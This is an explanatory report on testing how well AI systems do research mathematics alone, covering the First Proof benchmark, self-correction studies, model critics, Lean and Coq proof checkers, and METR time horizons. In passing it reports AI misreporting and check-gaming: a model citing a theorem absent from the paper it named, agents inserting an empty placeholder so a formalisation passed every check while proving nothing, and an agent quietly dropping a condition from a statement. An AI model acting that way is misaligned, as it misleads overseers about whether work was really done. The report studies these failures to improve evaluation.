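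The systems' costs often can't be compared directly with the contributors' time, because the two cover different work. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy, who contributed Problem 6, described four to five months of serious effort, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro proved the result for $11. However, Greene and McCoy had spent those months trying to prove a larger conjecture, and part of the work was realising that they could prove a stronger result. The AI received the finished statement of that result and only had to prove it.

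No system made substantial progress on Problem 4, about maps between four-dimensional boxes, which had taken the geometer Larry Guth about two weeks of part-time work. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro gave a supposed proof that deduced the answer from a theorem it attributed to one of Guth's earlier papers. The theorem was essentially the statement to be proved, and it does not appear in that paper.

This was an extreme case of a common fault. The systems tended to prove the routine parts of an argument in great detail, then skip the hardest step with a phrase like "standard arguments" or a reference that didn't support it. On Problem 5, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro misquoted a result at the very step it had called the "key point". The organisers thought a non-expert would have trouble finding the mistake.

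Problem 2 concerned a type of Möbius band, the loop made by joining the ends of a strip of paper after a half twist. Richard Schwartz, who contributed it, had recently solved a famous problem about such bands after working on it off and on for about four years. He wrote the new problem so that the systems couldn't use his published theorem directly. Before the test, he predicted that a good graduate student who knew his earlier solution could solve it fairly quickly, and said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own.

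Three systems solved Problem 2, all by adapting Schwartz's published argument to a different kind of map. Two of them didn't cite his paper, although parts of their proofs used the same letters as his for labels. Nobody helped the systems during the run, but the central idea came from Schwartz. Unpublished problems stop a system from copying a finished proof, but the system may still borrow the main idea from a similar one.

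### October: a penalty for wrong answers

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) allowed proofs of up to 12 pages and had referees score correctness, exposition and attribution separately. The organisers ran five systems between 2 and 5 October, again with 24 hours for each and no human input. Thirty reviewers graded the answers the following week, and First Proof published the results on 14 October.

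The correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and an answer counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. In June, a wrong proof and no answer both counted as failures, so a system was not penalised for submitting a proof that was probably wrong. In October, giving no answer scored zero. If a correct proof scores 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting a proof raises the expected score only if the proof is more than 50 per cent likely to be correct.

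A system that withholds its bad answers also leaves less of the sorting to people.

| System | Main model | Correct answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra with a single prompt | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the scores of all five systems in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*. They also report that Siege, Anthropic's entry, declined to answer five of the problems, so it got three right out of the five it attempted. MerLean got four right, but a mathematician might have to read ten of its proofs to find them. MerLean ranks above Siege by number of correct answers, but Siege may be more useful to someone with little time to check proofs.

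ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra alone but cost about 52 times as much ($1,888 versus $36). MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra but solved three fewer problems than the model alone. A harness can therefore make a good model perform worse, so a system's low score doesn't show that its underlying model is weak. Every problem was solved by at least one system.

Humanize cost about $2,000, and every answer it submitted contained major errors. It was the only entry built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Testers could run such a model entirely on their own machines, which would close the remaining gap in the June protocol. For now, the systems whose autonomy is easiest to verify are also much weaker at this kind of mathematics.

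Citations had improved since June but were still poor. Reviewers judged them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition. Proofs with these flaws can still be correct, but those that are hard to follow take longer to check.

OpenAI's model solved seven problems, up from five in June, and ProofCouncil solved nine, up from six. First Proof says that each solved two more than in June, which is true of ProofCouncil only if it gets credit for the June problem that it lost to server errors. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* allowed for this by giving the best June score as "six or seven".

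The rise is also hard to interpret because the problems and scoring changed, and each round had only ten problems. If October's problems were a random sample of similar lemmas, nine correct answers would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 55 per cent to nearly 100, and seven with about 35 to 93 per cent. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), a mathematician's essay, calls First Proof probably the most comprehensive picture available to research mathematicians, but warns that it hasn't run long enough for meaningful extrapolation.

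### What changes when developers run the test

In September, UCLA researchers, including several who had entered the June round, ran their own test of a new harness called Ansatz on the June problems. They counted ten passes out of ten, whereas the referees had passed only five of the answers from UCLA's June entry.

Much of the difference may be real, since Ansatz used a newer model and a different harness. But one of its ten passes was for a partial result, and a model rather than expert referees checked the proofs. Ansatz solved eight problems completely on its first attempt. It solved another only after the researchers let it continue beyond the original time limit and made it consult a model about its strategy.

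On the October problems, Ansatz solved eight within the time limit and a ninth after the researchers lifted it. This time another language model compared Ansatz's conclusions with the published answers but did not review the proofs. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues disclose all this and list both the forced consultation and the lifting of the limit as interventions. These disclosures make the results useful, but a reader who saw only "ten out of ten" would greatly overestimate how well the results compare with First Proof's scores.

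### What people still supplied

Before the October test began, the contributors chose the problems and stated each one precisely enough to prove. GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean could search the web during the test.

The contributors and the systems' developers also knew that a short proof existed, so the developers could tell a system to keep looking. In its prompt for the June round, OpenAI told the model not to return until it had a complete proof. A mathematician doing research often doesn't know whether a statement is true, let alone how long its proof will be.

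That knowledge can save a lot of time. The people who contributed June's Problem 7 spent two or three hours trying to prove a statement before they looked for a counterexample, which they found immediately. The systems had to work out for themselves that the answer was no, and all four did. But four of the ten June problems stated the result to be proved, so the systems could rule out a counterexample from the start. On two of the open-ended problems, Momus tried to prove the wrong answer.

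Testers could measure how much this knowledge helps by adding some false statements, and some that nobody has managed to prove, without saying which they are. A self-sufficient researcher should disprove the false ones and admit it is stuck on some of the others. Such problems would make the penalty for wrong answers more useful, because a system that always claimed success would lose points.

The developers wrote the harnesses, and ProofCouncil's harness probably accounted for the two problems it solved beyond GPT-6 Astra's seven. First Proof publishes the code, so anyone can look for mathematics that the developers built in for a particular problem.

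After the test, people also had to check which answers were right. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences that one of the main findings in June was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

### How far the October result goes

On the First Proof benchmark, ProofCouncil produced acceptable proofs of nine out of ten new research lemmas within 24 hours, without intervention, given precise statements and access to published mathematics. This result is much stronger evidence of self-sufficiency than OpenAI's February entry, even if OpenAI's staff contributed little, because outsiders know what system ran in October, how many attempts it made and how it performed on the whole set.

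The claim doesn't extend to a whole research project. The organisers regard finding interesting conjectures, definitions and frameworks as at least as important as proving results. In June, Abouzaid and colleagues admitted that they had no concrete proposals for an experiment measuring whether AI can do this. Proofs are easier to test because referees can decide within a few days whether one is correct, whereas mathematicians may need years to learn whether a new definition is useful.

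First Proof also can't test the most capable private systems, because its rules allow only public models. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved three long-standing problems, each far more ambitious than a ten-page lemma. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company released the AI's output for two but withheld a 1,147-page proof related to the third while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Experts can check whether the two released proofs are correct, but that won't show whether the AI worked alone, because a proof doesn't record how many attempts the AI made or what people told it.

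Anthropic and OpenAI, whose systems the project tests, have both given it money. Abouzaid and colleagues say that these donations don't pay the editors or directors. Publishing every answer and referee's report is a better safeguard, because outsiders can check whether the editors favoured a donor.

### Rules for tests in other fields

Most of the protocol doesn't depend on mathematics. The table adapts it to other work, with examples that testers could try.

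| Rule | Problem it prevents | Example in another field |
|---|---|---|
| Use problems that people have solved but not published | The system copies an answer | Bugs that a company has already fixed in its private software |
| Have the testers run the system, once per problem | Developers give hints or pick the best attempt | A hospital runs a diagnostic system on old cases, using its own computers |
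| Decide beforehand how to handle technical failures | A restart favours one system | Every system gets one automatic restart after a server error |
| Publish the code, answers and logs | Nobody can check for hidden help | A coding test releases every change that each system made |
| Hide the systems' names from the graders | Graders favour a system they expect to do well | Engineers review repairs without knowing which system made them |
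| Score a wrong answer below no answer | People have to sort good answers from bad ones | A diagnostic system loses points for a wrong diagnosis but not for referring the case to a doctor |
| Record the expected difficulty in advance | Testers call a problem easy once a system solves it | The engineer who fixed a bug writes down how long it took |

If the organisers can't run the systems, they can at least ask for complete transcripts. First Proof asked for them in an informal trial planned for the summer, in which members of the public could test any system on a smaller set of problems. Transcripts are weaker evidence than a run by the organisers because an entrant could leave out failed attempts, but they would have answered many of the questions about the February entries.

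The protocol is hardest to apply where a system needs people to act for it. An AI chemist, for example, may need technicians to mix its samples, and a good technician will notice a dangerous or pointless step and suggest a better one. Testers could have the technicians follow written instructions exactly, return the measurements without comment and refuse only unsafe requests. Every refusal should use the same message, because explaining what was wrong with the experiment could help the system improve it.

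## Testing whether a system can find and correct its own errors

First Proof needed 30 specialists to determine which of its systems' answers were right. A system that can't tell its correct answers from its wrong ones depends on people to do it, even if nobody intervenes during the run. In the Erdős sweep, mathematicians also had to sort through 212 answers that Aletheia's own checks had approved. More reliable checks would have spared them most of that sorting, and might have let Aletheia repair some of the wrong answers before returning them.

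### The generation-verification gap

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Multiplying 89 by 97 takes a few seconds, but finding two whole numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes much longer. A model with a similar advantage could produce several answers to a question, judge them itself and submit one that it rates as correct. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much this would help with a quantity they call the generation-verification gap:

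gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the model that produces the answers and g is the model that judges them. J(f) is the average quality of f's answers, which is the share that are correct if each question has one right answer. The term û_g is the score g gives an answer, and w turns that score into a weight, such as 1 for answers worth keeping and 0 for the rest. So f[w(û_g)] is f's answers after g has filtered them, and the gap is how much the filter raises their average quality. If f and g are the same model, the gap measures how much the model improves its answers by judging them itself.

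Intuitively, the gap is how much better a model is at judging answers than at producing them, but the formula doesn't subtract one accuracy from the other. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of questions right and approves every answer it gives. Its judgments are also 90 per cent accurate, but using them to filter its answers removes none, so the gap is zero.

In this invented example, a model has a 40 per cent chance of solving each problem on each attempt. It makes five attempts and submits the first one that the verifier accepts, or its first attempt if the verifier rejects them all.

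| Verifier | Correct answers it accepts | Wrong answers it accepts | Accepted answers that are correct | Gap | Success rate with five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 40% | 0 points | 40% |
| Poor | 60% | 50% | 44% | 4 points | 44% |
| Good | 90% | 10% | 86% | 46 points | 81% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% | 60 points | 92% |

With the good verifier, 0.4 × 0.9 = 36 per cent of all answers are correct and accepted, and 0.6 × 0.1 = 6 per cent are wrong but accepted. So 36/42, or 86 per cent, of the accepted answers are correct. Extra attempts can't raise the success rate above that figure, because the verifier will sometimes accept a wrong answer before it reaches a right one. With the poor verifier, even a thousand attempts would leave the success rate at 44 per cent.

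The example also assumes that the model's answers vary between attempts. If it always solved the same 40 of 100 problems and always failed the rest, no verifier could raise its success rate. A good verifier would still be useful, because people could use it to identify the 40 correct answers.

Song and colleagues measured how much models released up to 2024, before any post-training, gained from judging their own answers to mathematics problems. The smallest models gained nothing, although they solved some of the problems. Among larger models, the gain as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with the computing power used in pre-training, at least with some ways of asking for a judgment. The gain was also larger when a stronger model judged the answers, but smaller when a stronger model produced them. A critic that works well today may therefore work less well on a better model's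 answers, because the remaining errors are harder to spot.

### Self-correction in 2023

A filter can only choose among answers the model has already produced. Self-correction requires the model to detect an error and produce a better answer. Several papers in 2023 reported that language models could do this if someone prompted them to review their work.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) identifies a serious flaw in two of those studies. Both used the correct answer to decide when to stop. The model got another try only when its answer was wrong, so it had no chance to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

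That procedure can improve a score without any reasoning. Suppose a student gets 75 per cent on a test with four options per question. For each wrong answer, a teacher lets the student guess again from the remaining options, up to twice. Random guessing raises the score to about 83 per cent after one round and 92 per cent after two.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiments with and without this help. They asked a model a question, asked it to review its answer, and then asked the original question again with the review available to it. The questions included school mathematics problems from GSM8K and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge from CommonSenseQA.

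| Model and questions | First answer | Reviewed, stopping once correct | One review, no stop signal | Two reviews, no stop signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

The reviews appeared to improve the results when the stop signal was used, but made them worse without it. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the mathematics problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right one with a wrong one than the reverse.

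The instruction caused part of the trouble because it told the model to find problems. This helped GPT-3.5 notice in one case that it had subtracted a party's absent guests twice. In another, GPT-3.5 had correctly calculated that a man would spend $75 on yogurt, and the same instruction led it to report a mistake that wasn't there. More neutral instructions didn't solve the problem for two other models, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2. Some of the losses are too small to mean much. GPT-4-Turbo answered only 200 mathematics problems, so its drop from 91.5 to 90 per cent after two reviews represents three fewer correct answers. But chance can't explain GPT-3.5's loss of over 30 points on more than 1,200 questions about everyday knowledge.

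Huang and colleagues found two other unfair comparisons. In one, several copies of a model debated an answer and beat a single attempt. But a simple majority vote over nine responses, the same number the debate used, scored 88.2 per cent, while the debate scored 83.0. In the other, a model had to write sentences using every concept in a list of 20 to 30, but only the review prompt clearly said that all of them were required. When Huang and colleagues added that instruction to the first prompt, the model did better without the review.

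### Training models to correct themselves

The models in those experiments had little or no training in self-correction. Developers have since trained models to reason at length, mainly with reinforcement learning, which lets a model practise correcting its own mistakes. Training a model to copy corrections seems to work less well. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that training on artificial errors failed to teach self-correction, even when the errors were chosen to cover mistakes a model might plausibly make.

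*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes reactive correction, where a model responds to a visible contradiction or failed check, from proactive correction, where it rechecks an earlier step although nothing has obviously gone wrong. Proactive correction was largely absent in ordinary models but appeared consistently in reasoning models. Proactive correction matters because many bad arguments never produce a contradiction, and a model that only reacts to contradictions will follow such an argument to a wrong answer.

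*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this more directly by planting errors in the models' reasoning. The small reasoning model Qwen3-4B openly corrected the error in 43 per cent of cases on one set of mathematics problems and 82 per cent on another. In a further 20 and 11 per cent of cases, respectively, it reached the right answer but left the error in its written reasoning. On the first set, models from DeepSeek's R1 family rarely corrected an error openly but reached the right answer despite it in 55 to 78 per cent of cases, so counting only open corrections would miss nearly all the cases in which these models recovered from an error.

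Planted errors may be easier for a model to correct than its own. If a model wouldn't have made the planted error itself, it probably knows how to do that step correctly, whereas its own error may come from a misunderstanding that also affects its review. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a study by Li that fits this explanation. The study found that weaker models corrected a larger share of their errors than stronger models, whose errors were deeper. So a higher correction rate doesn't always mean a better system. A model that gets 50 of 100 problems wrong and fixes half of those errors finishes with 75 right, while one that gets 10 wrong and fixes only two finishes with 92.

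A harness can also help a model find and correct its errors. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that makes a model write its reasoning as separate steps, find the first bad one and start again from the last good one. Without access to the correct answers, the method corrected more wrong answers than it introduced, while existing self-correction systems could introduce more than they corrected.

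*AhaPro* (November 2026) still describes unaided self-correction as unreliable, but it cites experiments by Huang and colleagues that used models from 2023. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) also relies on earlier work, citing findings that self-correction can lower scores on harder problems. This evidence is a good reason not to assume that models can correct themselves, but it reveals little about the strongest models of late 2026. More recent evidence comes from Siege, Anthropic's First Proof entry, which withheld half of its answers. This suggests some ability to judge its own proofs, but two of the five answers it submitted were still wrong.

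### Models as critics

Many systems now use a separate critic to find errors. The critic may be another model or the same model with different instructions. It counts as part of the system, like the rest of a general harness, but its reliability limits the reliability of the whole system.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested critics on 21 AI-written proofs for First Proof's February questions. Mathematicians had already judged 11 valid and 10 invalid. Sun's critic splits a proof into small deductions and tries to write out each one in full. Asking a model to look for flaws in a whole proof often works badly, because plausible writing can hide a false step. For each step, the critic must list what the step takes from the proof itself, what it takes from other mathematics and which trivial rules it uses. Any outside theorem needs a proof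 or a precise source, and its conditions must hold in the case at hand.

The critic marks a step as verified if the longer argument works, and as flawed only if it can point to a definite error. It then reconsiders each supposed flaw, in case it has objected to a harmless convention. The critic accepts the proof only after verifying every step. It rejects the proof if it confirms a flaw or repeatedly fails to make progress.

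| Critic | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs caught (of 10) | Total (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reading the whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4, reading the whole proof | 7.3 | 8 | 15.3 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's step-by-step critic | 8 | 10 | 18 |

These are averages over three trials. To catch an invalid proof, a critic also had to identify a step that was actually wrong.

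Sun's critic accepted none of the ten invalid proofs, which is the most important requirement for a system whose work nobody will check afterwards. But it judged the same number of proofs correctly overall as the simpler critic that read one sentence at a time, because it caught one more invalid proof and wrongly rejected one more valid one. Ten invalid proofs are also too few to show that it is safe. A critic that accepted a quarter of all invalid proofs would still have about a 6 per cent chance of catching ten in a row.

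All three of the critic's wrong rejections concerned assumptions that specialists take for granted. One proof about certain groups assumed that they were linear, as people in that field normally do, but the critic did not make that assumption. It accepted the proof when given the original problem's conditions and a reference solution. Providing these is a reasonable way to diagnose the fault, but the reference solution would count as help in a test of self-sufficiency.

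With a single prompt to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps", Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right verdict on all 21 proofs. Sun suspects that its training data included public discussion of First Proof, in which case the result measures recall. Otherwise, the elaborate procedure was unnecessary. Testing the model on new proofs that nobody had discussed online would show which explanation is right.

*At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that combines a critic with checks a computer can run. It works on the Busy Beaver problem, which concerns Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. The problem asks for the most steps a machine of a given size can take before it halts, if it starts on a blank tape. Researchers still didn't know whether 1,094 of the machines with six states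 and two symbols ever halt. The system looks for short arithmetic rules that summarise long stretches of a machine's behaviour.

A known machine called Antihydra illustrates how the system can find an error. Two numbers, a and b, describe its tape at certain moments. In the example that Dos Santos and colleagues give, the model's first rules match the data it has seen:

- if b = 2k, the next pair is (a + 2, 3k + 2)
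- if b = 2k + 1, the next pair is (a − 1, 3k + 3)

The rules take (a, b) = (2, 8) to (4, 14). But if a is 0 and b is odd, they give a = −1, which is impossible. Ordinary simulation might not reach this case in billions of steps. The model can instead start a simulation from (0, 9), see that the machine halts, and add the missing rule. No person has to notice the problem, because the model can get the missing fact from the simulator.

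Once the rules predict every recorded step, the model drafts a proof of each rule. The same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then acts as two critics, one scoring the proof's correctness and the other its clarity, each as 0, 0.5 or 1. Unless both scores are 1, the model revises the proof using the criticism, for up to four rounds. An agent then turns the approved argument into a formal proof in Lean.

The system proved rules for 11 machines with no published analysis and for 15 that people had already studied. It is hard to tell how much the critics contributed, because the Lean agent could amend rules that turned out to be wrong. The final proofs therefore don't show how often the critics had approved a bad argument. Without Lean, people would have had to find the critics' mistakes.

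### Proof checkers

The main weakness of a model critic is that it can accept a false argument that sounds plausible. A proof checker such as Lean or Coq avoids this problem because it doesn't judge plausibility, but it can still contain bugs.

Aria relied on Coq's checks to prove 4,257 lemmas from Iris, a library for verifying software. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* removed the experts' proofs from four Iris modules and left the statements for Aria to prove again. Aria's first attempt worked for 79 per cent of the lemmas. It corrected its proofs of the other 884 using feedback from Coq, which gave the line where each proof failed, the error message and what remained to be proved. No lemma needed more than 28 retries.

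Coq's feedback raised the success rate from 79 to 100 per cent. It also identified the first attempts that had failed, so nobody had to look for them. Aria is therefore strong evidence that a system can correct its own errors when a program pinpoints them, but it doesn't show that the model would have found them by itself.

Iris is public, so the model, Claude Opus 4.7, may have learned from the original proofs. Apart from trivial cases, Aria's proofs differed from the originals, which makes copying less likely. Aria also proved 72 lemmas from an unfinished Lean version of Iris, 90 per cent of them on the first attempt. Nobody had proved these in Lean before, although Coq proofs of closely related lemmas existed.

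*LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) takes on the harder job of translating whole research papers into Lean. A paper leaves out routine steps and may contain mistakes, so the system has to find a structure for the formal proof as well as fill in the details. One agent drafts statements of all the lemmas, leaving gaps for the proofs. Another compares the main theorems with the ones that people asked for. Other agents then prove the lemmas, starting with those that don't depend on unproved ones, and report any that look false. A repair agent reads these reports alongside the original paper and fixes the plan for the proof.

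In three runs on two papers about Erdős problems, the system proved all seven target theorems and 258 lemmas and theorems in total. It also found a gap in a published proof, where one step relied on a lower bound that the paper's assumptions did not guarantee. One agent flagged the step, and another repaired the argument by weakening an earlier lemma.

The runs were autonomous, but people had designed the harness using what they learned from a failed run on one of the same papers. That earlier version ran for about 12 days without finishing. Its repair agent had no access to the original paper, so it invented mathematics that wasn't in it. People stepped in twice but couldn't rescue the run. They then gave the repair agent the paper, changed the rules for reporting a lemma as too hard, and started again. The new run finished in about three days. Both changes were general, so they don't count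 as help under the removal test, but people worked out why the first system kept going wrong.

### Whether the formal statement means what people intended

If a formal statement says the wrong thing, a proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

LeanMarathon ran into this problem several times. One target theorem is that a certain infinite sum can't be much larger than 1. Lean gives an infinite sum the value 0 by convention if it doesn't converge, so the first formal version of the theorem was true of divergent sums only because of this convention. A human reader would assume that the sum converges, but Lean needs that condition stated explicitly. The agents noticed the problem and added the condition. They also caught a lemma about random processes that was nearly empty because a process that never moves would satisfy it.

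These were real corrections, but the models caught the faulty statements after Lean had accepted them, and a model could just as easily miss one. When Zhang and colleagues tried to formalise OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, Lean's library lacked most of the number theory they needed. The agents made an empty stand-in for the missing objects and used placeholder values to get through a key step. The result passed every automatic check but, as the researchers admit, proved nothing real. The run stalled only because later steps required properties that the stand-in didn't have.

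An agent that can edit the file may also change the statement to make its job easier, as the agent in the compiler project did when it quietly dropped a condition. Aria's harness guards against this by checking that each target lemma is still there and unchanged. This check works because experts had written the lemmas years earlier, so it can't help with a new theorem that nobody has yet stated formally.

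A proof checker therefore removes the need for a human to check proofs, but a human still has to do most of the checking of statements. That is much less work than checking the whole proof. One of LeanMarathon's formal proofs runs to 8,513 lines, but a reader who trusts Lean can skip nearly all of them and check only the four target theorems and whichever of the 39 definitions they depend on. The reader still has to understand both the mathematics and Lean.

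The Busy Beaver system reduces the work further. Its agents may change the rules they are trying to prove, but not the formal definition of the Turing machine or its starting point. A set of rules is valid if each rule is provably true of that machine and the rules together cover every case it reaches. Every machine is defined in the same general form, so people could check that form once and reuse it for hundreds of machines. Dos Santos and colleagues nevertheless say they checked all the final statements by hand, except for some of the rediscoveries.

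As with other checks after a run, a person's report that a formal statement is wrong counts as help only if the system then gets another try. But a developer who relies on people to write or check the statements shouldn't claim that the system went from an ordinary mathematical question to a trustworthy answer without human involvement.

### Problems that no program can check

Most reasoning has no equivalent of Lean, but a program can sometimes check part of it. Tests can reveal bugs in code, although code that passes every test may still fail on other inputs. A simulator can expose a wrong prediction about a machine, and an experiment can expose one about a chemical, though experiments are slower and more expensive.

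For other questions, a system can make several attempts and take the majority answer. This works if its wrong answers vary enough for the right one to win the vote. If a misconception leads the model to the same wrong answer on most attempts, voting will select that answer. Voting is also hard to apply to long arguments such as proofs, since correct proofs may have little in common and flawed ones may reach the same conclusion.

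Factual questions are especially hard to check by thinking harder. A model that doesn't know when a treaty was signed has nothing to compare its guess with. Song and colleagues found that most of their models gained nothing from evaluating their own answers on such tasks. Access to a library or search engine would help, and a judge could allow it as long as nobody chose the sources for that question.

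That leaves model critics, whose reliability people have to measure. Suppose a critic approves 1,000 legal analyses, and experts grade a random 100 of them and find four seriously wrong. The best estimate is that about 40 of the 1,000 are seriously wrong, though with a sample of that size the true number could plausibly be from about 10 to 100. The experts read only a tenth of the analyses, and their grading doesn't count as help with any individual one. But the estimate applies only to similar cases from the same system, so the experts would have to grade a new sample after a major change to the model or the type of case.

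### A test that doesn't leak the answer

A fair test of self-correction must not give the system information about the correct answers, even indirectly. For example, if the tester asks for a second look only when an answer is wrong, the request reveals the mistake. The following procedure uses the precautions that Huang and colleagues recommend and some others.

1. Choose problems that nobody had solved when the model's training ended, and keep the answers on a separate computer. Put every requirement in the first prompt, so that the review can't supply a missing instruction.
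2. Save the system's first answer, then ask it to review that answer whether it is right or wrong. Use the same number of reviews for every problem, or let the system decide when to stop.
3. Use a neutral instruction. The critic prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) tells the model not to assume that the answer is correct or that it is wrong, and to report an error only if it can identify a specific one.
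4. Allow tools such as Lean or a simulator only if the system would have them in real use. Don't let it submit answers repeatedly to the program that grades the test.
5. After the run, count the wrong answers that became right and the right answers that became wrong. If the system wrote formal statements, have an expert check that they mean what the problem asked.
6. Give the same system the same computing budget for fresh attempts and a majority vote, or for fresh attempts that its own critic chooses between.
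7. Separately, give the critic a mixture of sound and flawed answers that it hasn't seen before, and report how often it accepts a flawed one and rejects a sound one.

Suppose a system answers 120 of 200 problems correctly, then reviews its answers. It fixes 25 of the 80 wrong answers but spoils ten of the right ones, so it finishes with 135 correct, or 67.5 per cent. A tester who stopped each review once the answer was correct would have protected those ten and reported 145, or 72.5 per cent. If a majority vote over several attempts at each problem gets 142 right with the same amount of computation, the system has some ability to correct itself, but its developer would do at least as well to use the vote and skip the reviews.

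## Testing whether a system stays reliable on long tasks

A system that answers single questions well may still be unable to work alone for a day, because a long task gives it more chances to make an error it doesn't detect.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose a task has n steps, a system gets each one right with probability p, and any error ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the chance of finishing correctly is pⁿ. A system that gets 99 per cent of steps right has about a 61 per cent chance of completing 50 steps without an error, but only a 5 per cent chance of completing 300.

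Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this formula to find the number of steps H that a system can complete with a success rate of s:

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent, that rises to 693 steps. This improvement of less than one percentage point would barely show in a test of short questions, yet it lets the system complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

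Recovering from errors makes a system more likely to finish a long task. If the first system repairs nine out of ten of its errors before they do damage, only one step in 1,000 goes permanently wrong, and its chance of completing 300 steps rises from 5 per cent to 74 per cent. Aria could prove lemmas for about 16 days partly because Coq rejected each faulty proof, so a mistake in one lemma couldn't affect the next.

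It is hard to count the steps in real work, since one person might divide the writing of a program into 20 steps and another into 2,000. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measures a task by the time a skilled person would need for it. He supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that human time, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. The success rate on a task of length t is then:

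success rate = 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with an eight-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task and a 25% chance of completing a 16-hour task. Its success rate is 80% on tasks of about 2.6 hours (0.32 times its horizon) and 99% on tasks of about seven minutes.

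A constant failure rate makes sense if a long task consists of many subtasks and failing any one of them means failing the whole task. Ord found that this model fitted the early data on AI agents about as well as a more complicated curve, which suggested that the agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. People did better on long tasks than the model predicts. They succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, from which the model predicts about 6 per cent success on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on over 20 per cent. They may have been better at repairing their mistakes, or the data may combine people of different abilities, with the strongest accounting for most of the successes on long tasks.

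### How METR measures time horizons

Ord's data came from METR, which introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check whether the agent succeeded.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current method. METR first pays professionals, who average about five years' experience, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, though METR has to rely on experts' estimates for some tasks.

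An agent then attempts each task six times, working alone until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the logarithm of the time a human takes to do the task, and finds the task length at which the predicted rate is 50 per cent.

METR's staff still choose a harness and fix faults using a separate set of practice tasks, restart runs when the equipment breaks, and check for cheating afterwards. None of this gives the agent any part of a solution, so a time horizon is a fairly good measure of what the agent can do without help.

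A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent with this horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. In METR's example, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes attempted tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

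The professionals were also new to each task. An employee who already knew the project would often finish sooner, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what that employee does in eight hours.

### From two hours to more than sixteen

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and thought growth might have accelerated in 2024.

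| Model | When METR published the figure | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 (corrected figure) | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours, but highly uncertain |

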